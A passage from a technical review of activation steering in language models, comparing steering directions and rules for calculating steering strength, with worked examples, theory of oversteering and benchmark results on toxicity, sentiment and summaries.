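Given these cosines, if the classifier's weights pointed along the direction at λ = 1, the calculated shift to reach the same target probability would be 2.2 to 4 times as long along the mean difference as along the CAV. The longer shift would increase both the steering effect and the side effects, so a target tuned for the CAV would probably be too strict for the mean difference.

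Sadeghi and Becker measured changes in the probabilities of given answers and words, but didn't score generated replies. A larger gap between the probabilities of a true answer and a false one doesn't always change which answer the model gives. They also computed and tested the truthfulness directions on questions from the same dataset.

### Detecting with one direction and pushing along another

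A classifier can decide when or how hard to steer, while the mean difference sets the direction. Sadeghi and Becker tried using a classifier to decide when to steer with their third concept, "unknown" (no correct answer in six attempts). Steering towards "unknown" makes the model more likely to reply that it doesn't know.

They looked mainly at uncertain errors, which are wrong answers that the model seldom repeats when asked again. Steering along the mean difference on every question raised the share of these that became "I don't know" by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Steering along the best detector's direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points. Only Llama showed a clear difference, so the gap between the direction that detects best and the one that steers best seems smaller for this concept.

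Steering only the questions the probe flagged gave gains of 29, 25 and 17 points, and fewer correct answers turned into "I don't know". A weaker push on every question, with the same loss of correct answers, gave gains of 25, 12 and 15 points. The comparison is rough for Qwen and Gemma, where the matched loss was only about four correct answers. A simpler signal, the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer, filtered questions better than the probe did in Llama, but not in Qwen.

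The formula with w·d would use the classifier to set the size of the push as well. Sadeghi and Becker used the same strength for every flagged question, so they did not test that version.

### Do trained classifiers behave the same way?

All of these directions come from a formula, whereas GCAV trains its classifiers by logistic regression. Sadeghi and Becker state that their results concern the formula's directions. When the training groups are perfectly separable, as they usually are for GCAV, reducing the penalty on large weights moves a logistic classifier toward the boundary with the widest margin between the groups. The direction of that boundary may not resemble the Fisher discriminant.

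Sadeghi and Becker cite earlier studies that compared trained probes with the mean difference, and some of these found that the mean difference steers better. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also compares the two, on six concepts such as sycophancy and corrigibility in Llama-3.1-8B. Success is measured as the increase in the share of 50 prompts that produced the desired behaviour. The mean difference did better than the trained probe on three concepts, equally well on two and worse on one. Its average was 19.7%, against 17.3% for the probe. Each prompt accounts for two percentage points, and the only gap of more than three prompts was on coordination with other AI systems (38% against 24%), so this is slight evidence for the mean difference at best.

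Zhao and colleagues mainly wanted to clean up both kinds of direction, the probe and the mean difference. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. They find the features whose average strength differs most between the two groups of examples, keep the top 1,000 to 10,000 out of 131,072, and set the rest to zero. They then rebuild the activations from the remaining features, add back the part of each original activation that the autoencoder failed to capture, and compute either direction from the result.

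They report that cleaning improved the trained probes on four concepts and the mean difference on five. But those counts use the best of four settings for each concept, chosen and scored on the same 50 prompts. When the same setting was used for all six concepts, the cleaned probes averaged between 12.3% and 16.3%, depending on the setting, which is below the 17.3% of the ordinary probes. The cleaned mean difference averaged 19.0% to 23.3% and beat the ordinary version in three of the four settings. So cleaning may help the mean difference a little, but it hasn't been shown to improve the classifier's direction. They steered only at layer 25 of 32, which may be late for concepts like these.

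### Two opposite ideas of a small shift

Covariance units make movement cheap along axes where activations vary widely. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, make it expensive. They reason that steering towards one feature also changes how strongly an activation aligns with all the others, and that a change along heavily used directions disturbs more of them. Their cost for a shift s is

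s·(Ms)

where M is the average of hhᵀ over activations h from ordinary text. M is large in directions where those activations are large. Their method, COAST, keeps the length of the activation fixed, requires a chosen cosine with the target direction, and searches for the activation that meets both conditions at the lowest cost.

The two ways of measuring a shift's size lead to opposite answers. If the variances from the example, 4 and 0.04, serve as M, the smallest shift by COAST's kind of measure that raises the logit by 4 is about (0.0002, 0.40), which moves even less along the first axis than the ordinary minimal shift does. When size is measured in covariance units and the target is set on the classifier's score, the best shift runs along the mean difference. It runs along the Fisher discriminant when size is measured as in COAST and the target is set on the component along the mean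 difference, if one leaves aside the fixed length and uses the within-class covariance as M.

In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the cost correlated strongly with lost accuracy on each of six benchmarks (r below −0.9). However, almost any measure of the size of a shift would show a similar correlation, because the data points include different steering strengths, and stronger steering both raises the cost and lowers accuracy.

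A fairer test compares COAST with plain rotation, which also preserves length but penalizes movement equally in every direction. Across four models, COAST's average accuracy differed from plain rotation's by −0.25 to +0.33 percentage points, and its steering success by −0.7 to +2.1 points. Nguyen and colleagues report much larger advantages over simple addition, up to 20 points of accuracy at the same steering success. Most of that probably comes from preserving length, since plain rotation does nearly as well as COAST.

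Sadeghi and Becker found that, per unit of length, the mean difference disturbed neutral text somewhat more than the best detector's direction did. This is the reverse of what we would expect from covariance units, so those units are a poor guide to side effects. The reason to prefer the mean difference is its larger effect on the behaviour, which outweighs the extra disturbance when the concept is truthfulness.

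### Hiding the concept from every linear classifier

There is another route to the mean difference, and it keeps the ordinary ruler. LEACE, a method from Belrose and colleagues, looks for an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that removes a concept from activations so thoroughly that no linear classifier can predict it better than chance. Among all such maps, it picks the one that moves activations least on average, in ordinary squared distance. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, build on this result. For one concept that is either present or absent, the solution simplifies to

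e′ = e − ((w·e − w·ē)/(w·Δμ))·Δμ

where ē is the average activation and w is the Fisher discriminant. The map reads the concept along w and moves the activation along Δμ. It is the formula for the strength along any direction again, with the average activation's score as the target.

The ordinary minimal shift runs along w because it only has to change one classifier's score. In the two-axis example, if every activation moves along w until all have the same score, that classifier can no longer separate the groups. But the groups' averages are still almost 2 units apart on the first axis, and a newly trained classifier would reach an AUROC of about 0.76 if the groups are Gaussian. Moving along the mean difference instead makes the two averages equal, which leaves a linear classifier nothing to use. This is a reason to expect the mean difference to work better if later layers also read the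 concept roughly linearly, but not along w.

Gaintseva and colleagues prove that the common practice of subtracting an activation's component along the mean difference is a special case of LEACE. This subtraction is optimal when the activations have zero mean, equal variance on every axis and no correlations between axes, in which case w and Δμ point the same way. They also derive a version that doubles the shift to reverse a concept instead of removing it. MidSteer extends this to replacing one concept with another.

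LEACE moves every activation to the average score, so it pushes those that showed little of the concept *towards* the concept. That suits its purpose of hiding the concept. A user who only wants less toxic text would do better to take only the direction from LEACE and keep GCAV's one-sided condition.

### When a straight boundary fits badly

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption, made so far in this report, that one straight direction suits all inputs. They clustered the activations for one concept, corrigibility, and computed a mean difference for each cluster. The cluster differences were substantially unlike the overall mean difference, which suggests that a single direction is a compromise between inputs that need different ones.

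They also trained networks called variational autoencoders to compress the activations, and compared distances along the learned surface with straight-line distances. The ratio was often well above 1, which they take as grounds to reject the linear picture. But the straight-line distances were measured in the compressed space, so a flat set of activations could also give ratios far from 1 if the networks had stretched or shrunk it. The clusters are therefore probably the better evidence.

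Curveball steering replaces the straight path with a curved one:

1. Map the activation into a new space with polynomial kernel PCA, a technique whose coordinates are built from products of the original entries, so that a straight line there can be a curve in activation space.
2. Move a set distance along the difference between the two groups' averages in the new space.
3. Map the result back to an ordinary activation, which is only possible approximately, and restore the part of the original activation that the first step had left out.

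The same step in the new space can shift different inputs in different directions and by different amounts. On artificial data, this made little difference when the surface was nearly flat. When the surface was strongly curved, straight steering pushed points far off it, while the curved method kept them about three times closer to it.

The results on language models are mixed. Raval and colleagues tested two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. On multiple-choice questions about four behaviours, such as power-seeking and corrigibility, curved steering beat the mean difference in seven of eight cases. In Llama, for example, the probability of the power-seeking answer rose by 47 percentage points with curved steering and by 16 with the mean difference. In open-ended replies scored for humour, rudeness, excitement and sadness, curved steering won three of eight cases,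 tied one and lost four. Some of the losses were large. In Llama, rudeness rose by 26 points out of 100 with curved steering and by 86 with the mean difference.

Curved steering also takes more computation, because kernel PCA compares each new activation with the stored training examples, and the datasets contained 8,000 to 10,000 conversations per attribute. The method doesn't calculate a strength from a target probability, since the distance in the second step is a fixed setting. A linear classifier trained in the new space would allow the closed-form calculation there, but the mapping back to the original space is approximate, so the final activation could still miss the target.

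## How strong can steering be before the text loses coherence?

Steering too strongly makes the text incoherent, even along a good direction. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains mathematically how this happens. The paper studies fixed multiples of the mean difference, not strengths calculated from a classifier, but many of its results should apply to any large shift.

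### A simplified model of next-token prediction

The theory uses a much simpler model than a real language model. Each token in its vocabulary belongs to exactly one concept, and each context (the text so far) contains tokens from only one concept. A token has the same probability after every context from its own concept, and a single lower probability after all other contexts. The model has no layers. It has one vector for each context, which it multiplies by a matrix to get a score for every token. Training can set each vector freely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume that the trained model's probabilities exactly match the frequencies in its data.

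They accept that this is unrealistic, since real contexts mix concepts and an abstract concept rarely corresponds to a fixed set of words. In return, steering has an exact formula. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after contexts with the target concept, minus its average log-probability after contexts without it. M(z) is positive for the target concept's own tokens and zero or negative for all others. Adding m times the mean difference to a context's vector changes the token's probability from p(z) to

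p_m(z) = p(z)·exp(m·M(z)) / Σ p(z′)·exp(m·M(z′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

For example, suppose there are only four tokens. "Ecstatic" and "glad" belong to the concept of joy, and "rain" and "frost" to the concept of weather. After a joyful context, their probabilities are 0.40, 0.50, 0.08 and 0.02. After a weather context, they are 0.02, 0.08, 0.60 and 0.30. Their M values are therefore about 3.0, 1.8, −2.0 and −2.7. The table shows what steering towards joy does after a weather context.

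| Multiplier m | ecstatic | glad | rain | frost | Joy in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

A multiplier of 1 reproduces the probabilities that normally follow a joyful context. Multipliers above 1 push the model beyond anything in its training data, and "ecstatic" becomes so likely that even the other joyful word loses probability.

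### Why most token probabilities rise and then fall

The rate at which a token's probability changes with m is

p_m(z)·(M(z) − average M)

where the average weights each token's M by its current probability. A token therefore gains while its own M is above the average and loses once it is below. The average itself always rises with m, because its rate of change is the variance of M, which can't be negative. Sooner or later it overtakes almost every token.

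In the example, the average M is −1.8 without steering and 1.9 at a multiplier of 1. "Glad" has an M of 1.8, so its probability peaks just before m reaches 1. "Ecstatic" has the highest M, so the average stays below it and its probability keeps rising. "Frost" has the lowest M, so its probability falls throughout. "Rain" peaks at a slightly negative multiplier, so its probability falls for all positive m. The target concept's tokens generally peak later than the others because their M values are higher. This leaves a range of strengths in which unrelated words are fading but the model still has several relevant ones to choose from.

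The peak's position depends on the context. If the context is already joyful, the probabilities start in the table's third row (m = 1), and a multiplier of 1 moves them to the fourth (m = 2). The probability of "glad" now peaks at a multiplier just below zero, so any positive steering makes the word less likely. A multiplier of 1 therefore turns weather text into ordinary joyful text but narrows the vocabulary of text that is already joyful.

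Taimeskhanov and colleagues take this as a reason to set the strength separately for each input, but they leave a rule for finding the best range for each prompt to future work. The finding supports the general idea behind GCAV, which would not steer a context that is already joyful enough, but it doesn't show that a classifier's probability is the right way to choose the strength.

### The concept's probability and the cost to prediction

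A concept's total probability, F, is the sum of its tokens' probabilities. The slope of its log-odds, ln(F/(1 − F)), with respect to m is the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. For the target concept this slope is always positive, so F rises along an S-shaped curve. In the example, the log-odds of joy are −2.2, 2.2 and 6.8 at multipliers of 0, 1 and 2, which is nearly a straight line. The log-odds model of Bigelow and colleagues assumes an exactly straight line, but here the slope can vary, which stretches or squeezes the S-shaped curve.

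Other concepts can behave differently. One whose tokens all have lower M values than the rest of the vocabulary becomes steadily less likely. A concept whose M values are all in between may gain at first, but its probability goes to zero under very strong steering in either direction. (The discussion of the theorem describes this as a return to the unsteered value, which contradicts the formula.)

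To measure the overall damage, the theory uses cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens of ordinary text, which is also the logarithm of perplexity. For small multipliers, steering raises it by about

½·m²·(average variance of M)

The increase in loss has no linear term in m because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum, where the loss curve is flat. Mild steering therefore raises the loss only slightly, but doubling the strength quadruples the increase. If weather and joyful contexts are equally common in the example, a multiplier of 0.1 raises perplexity by about 1% and a multiplier of 0.2 raises it by about 4%.

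Steering always raises a model's cross-entropy on ordinary text, but the increase isn't a pure measure of lost coherence. Some of it is the intended effect, since a model deliberately made more joyful should predict ordinary text less well. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' conclusion that steering always makes a model perform worse is therefore true of how well it predicts ordinary text, but not necessarily of its coherence.

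### Why very strong steering hides the prompt

Normalisation explains what happens inside a real transformer at extreme steering strengths, but the simplified model can't show this because it has no layers. A transformer rescales the activation to a standard size before each attention and feed-forward part, and again before it scores the vocabulary. This keeps the activation's direction but discards most of the information about its length.

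Suppose two prompts have opposite activations, (10, 0) and (−10, 0), and the steering vector is (0, 1). Adding 100 times this vector gives (10, 100) and (−10, 100), which point only 11 degrees apart. With a multiplier of 1,000, the angle is about 1 degree. After normalisation, the later layers receive nearly the same input for both prompts.

Those layers can't restore the difference either. Each one works from a rescaled input, so what it adds to the residual stream stays limited however large the steering vector gets. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the multiplier increases, the token scores approach those the model would compute from the steering vector alone. The output then no longer depends on the prompt, and cross-entropy levels off.

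Much of the repetition in oversteered text probably occurs because every position gets nearly the same scores, which makes the same few words the most likely choice each time. The strength at which this begins depends on the length of the shift relative to that of the activation, so it is probably lower at early layers, where activations are shorter.

### Checks on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to a Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered the models towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. For each concept, they generated 500 texts that expressed it and compared them with 500 that either expressed the opposite or came from the steered model with an empty prompt.

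Most of the plotted token probabilities rose and then fell as steering strength increased. A few kept rising, usually those of words related to the concept, such as "happiness" and "ecstatic" for joy. However, the plots include only the eight likeliest tokens at a multiplier of 200, so they give little information about the rest of the vocabulary. The theory predicts that the tokens with the highest M will come to dominate, which happened at the last layer but generally not at middle layers.

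The S-shaped curve for concepts held in most cases, with exceptions mostly at early layers and for harder concepts such as lying. Sometimes the most likely token was a punctuation mark, so the text broke down without expressing the concept. The measurements also depend on a lenient judge, Gemma 3 12B. It counted a concept as present if the text contained any related word, so even gibberish could score highly. When Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil, the judge accepted words such as "cold" and "sad", which produced a false early rise in the concept score. A stricter prompt for the judge largely removed this rise.

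The cross-entropy results were the clearest. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy was lowest near zero steering in every model, rose as steering got stronger in either direction, and then levelled off.

From all this, Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a two-step rule for choosing the strength:

1. Find the largest strength at which the model still works, meaning that its probabilities haven't collapsed onto a few tokens and its output still depends on the prompt.
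2. Between zero and that limit, choose the strength that expresses the concept most while keeping the loss of quality, such as the rise in cross-entropy, within a set budget.

The rule narrows the search but doesn't eliminate it. For methods like GCAV, the limit from the first step could cap the calculated strength, and the second step would tune the target probability.

### Keeping activations within the normal range

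In-distribution steering, from Vogels and colleagues, calculates a ceiling for each token from activations that the model produces on its own. The preparation at each layer has four steps:

1. Collect the activations at the last token of prompts on which the model shows the target behaviour (the positive group) and of prompts on which it doesn't. The steering vector is the mean difference.
2. Reduce the number of dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Keep enough of them to account for 40% of the variance.
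3. In this smaller space, measure how far activations are from the positive group's average using the Mahalanobis distance, which is distance in the group's covariance units (standard deviations, adjusted for correlations).
4. Set a limit, r, at the 95th percentile of the positive group's own distances.

During generation, the method applies the largest multiple of the steering vector that keeps the activation within the limit. Step 2 has to reduce the number of dimensions because distances become uninformative when there are thousands of them. In tests on Gemma-2-2B, the method worked best when this reduction kept 30% to 42% of the variance.

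An exact formula gives the multiple. Let x be the reduced activation, measured from the positive group's average and rescaled so that its ordinary length equals its Mahalanobis distance. Let u be the steering vector after the same reduction and rescaling. Steering with a multiplier m moves x to x + m·u, so the condition is

||x + m·u||² ≤ r²

Multiplying out the left-hand side gives

a·m² + b·m + c ≤ 0, with a = ||u||², b = 2(u·x) and c = ||x||² − r²

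Because a is positive, this quadratic is an upward-opening curve, and the condition holds between the two points where it crosses zero. There are two cases:

- If b² − 4ac is zero or more, the line along which steering moves the activation meets the permitted region. The largest allowed multiplier is the point where it leaves again, m = (−b + √(b² − 4ac))/(2a).
- If b² − 4ac is negative, the line misses the region. The method then uses m = −b/(2a), which brings the activation as close to the positive average as the line allows.

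For example, in two dimensions with a bell-shaped positive group, the limit r is about 2.45. If the steering direction is u = (1, 0) and the activation is x = (−4, 1), the multiplier is 6.23, which moves the activation to (2.23, 1), on the far edge of the region. If x = (−4, 3), no multiplier can bring the activation into the region. In-distribution steering then uses a multiplier of 4, which moves the activation to (0, 3), still outside the region at 3 standard deviations from the average.

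The region is also only a rough guide to which activations are normal. At the 40% setting, PCA drops more than half of the variance, so an activation inside the region could still be extreme in a dropped direction. The limit is based on activations at the last tokens of prompts, but steering continues through the reply, where normal activations may look different.

### The smallest shift and the largest permitted one

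GCAV uses the smallest shift that is strong enough, while in-distribution steering uses the largest shift that isn't too strong. Suppose activations have one dimension and are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of −2 when the concept is absent and +2 when it is present. The ideal classifier then has a weight of 4 and b = 0.

The classifier's logit is four times the activation, so an activation at −2 has a logit of −8. A target probability of 0.9 corresponds to a logit of 2.197, so GCAV's minimal shift moves the activation to 2.197/4, or about 0.55, a distance of 2.55. The positive group has an average of 2, and about 95% of it lies within 1.96 of that average, so in-distribution steering moves the activation to 2 + 1.96 = 3.96, a distance of 5.96. GCAV would need a target probability of about 0.9999999 to move it as far.

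GCAV's minimal shift avoids needless changes. It leaves an activation at +2 unchanged because the classifier's probability is already far above 0.9, whereas in-distribution steering moves it to 3.96. The advantage of in-distribution steering is that it corrects overshooting. If an activation is already at 5, the formula gives a negative multiplier and brings it back to 3.96, while GCAV leaves it at 5.

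GCAV has no such limit. If heavy regularisation had reduced the classifier's weight from 4 to 0.5, the same target probability of 0.9 would move the activation to 4.39, which is outside the normal range.

A minimal shift can also leave an activation in an abnormal place by stopping too soon. If the two groups average −6 and +6 instead, still with a standard deviation of 1, the ideal weight is 12 and a target of 0.9 moves the activation to only 0.18. That is about 6 standard deviations from both averages, in a gap where the model almost never produces an activation. The classifier assigns it a probability of 0.9 because it is slightly on the positive side, but that probability only compares the two groups and doesn't measure whether the activation resembles either of them. With more dimensions, the minimal shift also changes nothing at right angles to the classifier's weights, so an activation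 that was unusual in those directions stays unusual.

The two rules could be combined by using the classifier to choose the strength and the in-distribution limit to cap it. Vogels and colleagues don't test this.

One piece of evidence that excessive strength makes text break down is a comparison of average multipliers in Gemma-2-2B. On harmful requests, MERA's formula averaged 0.28 and often produced nonsense, while in-distribution steering averaged 0.12 and didn't. But on questions about short-term rewards, MERA also averaged 0.28, and its text remained about as predictable as text from in-distribution steering. Steering vectors for different behaviours differ in length, so the same multiplier can shift activations much more in one case than in another. An average also hides peaks at particular layers and tokens.

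### Repetition and invented facts in summaries

Steering can make text worse well before the text becomes incoherent. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) tested this in *Beyond Multiple Choice* with summaries, which readers can compare with the source text. They steered thirteen models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, while the models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. The steering vectors were mean differences for sentiment, toxicity, readability and topic, applied with fixed multipliers from −5 to 5.

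Steering changed sentiment, readability and topic as intended, but multipliers above 2 or below -2 seriously damaged the summaries. To check their automatic measures, Braun and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate 250 summaries from 0 to 1. The table gives its ratings of faithfulness to the source and of fluency, along with the share of two-word sequences that were unique, which is lower when text is repetitive.

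| Multiplier | Faithfulness | Fluency | Unique word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Quality barely changes between −1 and 1 and then drops quickly, much as the theory's flat-bottomed cost curve would suggest.

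Braun and colleagues describe the text declining in two stages as steering gets stronger. The model first invents facts that suit the steering, then repeats words associated with the concept. In one case, a small Llama model summarised an article about the airline Finnair. Without steering, it wrote that people on social media had criticised the airline for its handling of the MH17 air disaster. With a multiplier of 1.5 towards positive sentiment, it began by praising the airline's efforts to reassure passengers.

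The formula for token probabilities suggests how this could happen. Steering multiplies a word's odds by the same factor whether or not the article supports it, so "praised" can become more likely than "criticised" even when "criticised" fits the article much better. Once the model has written "praised", it has to continue the sentence to fit that word.

At a multiplier of 1.5, the fluency rating in the table had fallen by 0.29 and the faithfulness rating by only 0.09, so the ratings don't show factual accuracy failing before fluency. The summaries probably came from readability steering, since their simplicity scores changed strongly with the multiplier. Braun and colleagues found that readability steering was less likely than sentiment steering to make the model invent content. They also acknowledge that automatic ratings may miss subtle factual errors.

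Toxicity steering did the most damage. In Llama 8B, quality dropped sharply above a multiplier of 1, but toxic language appeared only from about 2, often as loops of swear words. Steering away from toxicity with a fixed multiplier also changed the text, even though the unsteered summaries contained almost no toxic language. With a multiplier of −1.5, a small Llama model turned an article about soaring energy bills into rambling praise of warmth and family life, and at −5 it wrote little except "and and and". A minimal shift would have been zero if a classifier had correctly recognised the text as harmless.

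Braun and colleagues tried a simple version of this idea. At each token, they skipped steering if the activation was already past the positive average on the line from the negative average to the positive one. In Gemma 3 4B, this reduced the damage but usually weakened the steering effect too. For sentiment in chat summaries, the damage fell with no measurable loss of control. The method only switches a fixed multiplier on or off, so these results don't show whether calculating the strength would work better.

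### Combining moderate steering with a prompt

Asking for the desired quality in the prompt hardly affected how well the models wrote. Prompting gave weaker control than steering in small models but about equal control in larger ones. Using both worked better than either alone. In Gemma 3 12B, a multiplier of 0.5 with a matching instruction moved average sentiment to about 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Steering without the instruction needed a multiplier of about 1.5 for the same change, and fluency ratings had begun to fall by that point.

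At multipliers above 1, topic steering damaged summaries more when combined with a matching prompt than when used alone. The advantage of adding a prompt is that less steering is needed, and this advantage shrinks as the multiplier grows. Strong steering harmed larger models less than small ones. Larger models also follow instructions well, so a prompt alone may be enough for them when only moderate control is needed.

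## Do calculated strengths work better than a fixed coefficient?

Calculated strengths usually do better than fixed coefficients in published comparisons, but most of these comparisons vary other things besides the strength. A test of the strength rule alone would use the same steering direction and layers for both methods, and would tune the fixed coefficient as carefully as the target probability. The studies closest to this find that calculated strengths have the clearest advantage on inputs that need no steering, which a fixed coefficient steers anyway.

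### GCAV against Activation Addition

Zhang and colleagues tested GCAV on two sets of 1,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, one containing the most toxic prompts and the other chosen at random. They scored the replies for toxicity from 0 to 1 with the Perspective API, an online classifier. The table lists average toxicity, then the perplexity of the prompt and reply together, for the chat and base versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

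| Method | Chat, most toxic | Chat, random | Base, most toxic | Base, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.181 / 13.7 | 0.096 / 19.2 | 0.415 / 6.2 | 0.112 / 3.1 |
| Prompt asking for harmless text | 0.191 / 60.0 | 0.101 / 18.3 | 0.445 / 4.3 | 0.125 / 4.3 |
| Activation Addition | 0.162 / 34.1 | 0.085 / 12.6 | 0.403 / 6.6 | 0.106 / 3.1 |
| GCAV-Input | 0.123 / 8.2 | 0.067 / 9.5 | 0.349 / 4.4 | 0.101 / 3.5 |
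| GCAV-Output | 0.088 / 21.3 | 0.062 / 6.1 | 0.396 / 5.5 | 0.100 / 3.4 |

On the chat model's most toxic prompts, GCAV-Output cut toxicity by 51%, while Activation Addition cut it by 10%. The base model responded much less. GCAV-Input worked best there, cutting toxicity by 16%, compared with 4% for GCAV-Output and 3% for Activation Addition.

GCAV-Output raised perplexity from 13.7 to 21.3 on the chat model's most toxic prompts, but this is weak evidence that it made the text less coherent. The perplexity of the replies alone fell slightly, from 74.9 to 71.8, and GCAV-Input's perplexity was below the unsteered model's on both measures. Perplexity also changed for reasons that have little to do with steering. Asking for harmless text more than quadrupled it on the toxic prompts and slightly lowered it on the random ones. A few very odd replies can dominate an average like this.

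In the sentiment test, the model had to write positive continuations of 1,000 negative film reviews, each cut off after 32 tokens. On the chat model, GCAV-Output succeeded 55.7% of the time, a simple prompt 52.8%, GCAV-Input 50.1% and Activation Addition 42.4%. On the base model, the success rates were 48.3%, 47.8%, 46.9% and 45.5%, in the same order. Sampling error on 1,000 reviews is about 1.6 percentage points, so both GCAV methods clearly beat Activation Addition on the chat model, but GCAV-Output's lead over prompting isn't clear on either model. Prompting also had the lowest perplexity on both models.

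These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the strength rule, because GCAV and Activation Addition also steer along different directions and the test doesn't hold the steered layers constant. Comparing the two versions of GCAV gives a rough idea of how much the direction matters, since they share a strength rule but select training examples differently. On the chat model's most toxic prompts, switching versions changed toxicity by 0.035, nearly half the gap between GCAV-Output and Activation Addition. On the base model's most toxic prompts, switching versions changed toxicity by more than the gap between GCAV-Output and Activation Addition.

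GCAV's steering strength positively correlates with a prompt's toxicity, but this shows only that the classifier gives higher scores to more toxic prompts, not that calculated strengths work better than a fixed coefficient. A direct test would have applied the average of GCAV's strengths to every prompt along the same direction.

### LiSeCo and the inputs that needed no steering

Because only half of their test prompts led the unsteered model to unwanted text, Cheng and Amo Alonso could look separately at the inputs that needed steering and those that didn't. They compared LiSeCo with three alternatives:

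- Activation Addition, with a fixed coefficient.
- Linear AcT, which learns a scaling factor and an offset for each entry of the activation, so that activations from toxic text become distributed like those from harmless text.
- The instruction-tuned version of each model, with a prompt asking for positive and harmless text (or for Spanish).

On the prompts that needed steering, LiSeCo moved text from English to Spanish almost perfectly, with the lowest perplexity of the methods compared. It was about level with Linear AcT at reducing negativity and ahead of the other two methods. For toxicity, Cheng and Amo Alonso claim only that it was competitive. The toxicity comparison used only 80 to 93 prompts per model, each chosen because it had led to one toxic reply. Some of these prompts would have produced harmless text on a second try without steering. This somewhat inflates every method's improvement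 over the unsteered model, but it doesn't favour one method over another.

LiSeCo's benefit was more distinctive on the other half of the prompts, where it left the text's toxicity or sentiment and its perplexity close to the unsteered model's. This is as expected, since its rule sets the shift to zero whenever the classifier's output is already within bounds. Prompting and Activation Addition made the text less natural, as did Linear AcT to a lesser extent.

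Linear AcT complicates the contrast between calculated and fixed strengths because its shift also depends on the activation, but it has no range of activations that it leaves unchanged. It nearly tied with LiSeCo on negativity but had larger side effects on text that was already fine. This suggests that applying no shift when none is needed matters more than the exact size of the shift.

Activation Addition was a weak baseline in this comparison. Its direction came from a single pair of words, such as "toxicity" and "kindness", while LiSeCo's toxicity and sentiment probes were each trained on 24,000 labelled texts. Cheng and Amo Alonso applied the fixed vector at one layer and LiSeCo at every layer from the eighth onward. They also report that every coefficient of 1 or more produced strings of repeated tokens, yet the setting they chose as best had a coefficient of 1. For sentiment, they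 list the pair of words as running from "optimism" to "despair". Unless that order is a slip in the write-up, the baseline was steering towards negative text, which is the wrong direction.

### A benchmark with one direction for every method

Vogels and colleagues used the mean difference as the direction for every method, which removed one of these differences. They compared in-distribution steering, which steers as strongly as it can while keeping activations within their normal range, with MERA's threshold formula and with fixed coefficients of 1 and 1.5. The tests covered six models and seven short-answer datasets, including spam detection, MMLU and multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as corrigibility.

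Their score, Steering Performance Impact (SPI), comes from Hedström and colleagues. If A is the share of correct or desired answers without steering and A′ is the share with steering, then

SPI = (A′ − A)/(1 − A) if A′ is greater than A

SPI = (A′ − A)/A otherwise

An SPI of 1 means that all answers are good after steering, 0 means no net change, and −1 means that no good answers are left. If steering raises the share of good answers from 60% to 80%, it removes half of the bad answers, so SPI is 0.5. If the share falls from 60% to 45%, a quarter of the good answers are lost and SPI is −0.25. Gains and losses of the same size get very different scores when the share before steering is far from one half. Starting from 90%, a gain of five points scores 0.5 and a loss of five points only −0.06, so an average over many tasks can hide some of the harm.

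In-distribution steering had the best average rank, 1.67, followed by MERA at 1.93, the fixed coefficient of 1.5 at 2.52 and the fixed coefficient of 1 at 3.07. The table gives the average SPI over the seven datasets.

| Model | In-distribution steering | MERA | Fixed, 1.5 | Fixed, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
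| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.07 | −0.01 |

The model mattered more than the method. In-distribution steering ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 across models, while the largest gap between methods within one model was 0.36.

Calculated strengths brought larger gains than fixed coefficients but not fewer failures. In-distribution steering and MERA each made answers worse in seven of the 42 combinations of model and dataset, and each fixed coefficient did so in six. On MMLU, Qwen-2.5-7B lost about half of its correct answers with both calculated strengths, while the fixed coefficients improved its score slightly.

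The fixed coefficients may not have been strong enough for a fair comparison. In all six models, 1.5 did better on average than 1, so a larger coefficient might have done better still. Vogels and colleagues probably also steered different layers with the fixed coefficients than with the calculated strengths. In Gemma-2-2B, the fixed coefficient of 1 averages only 0.08 over all layers and tokens, which suggests that they applied it at about one layer in twelve. The calculated strengths averaged between 0.12 and 0.33, depending on the rule.

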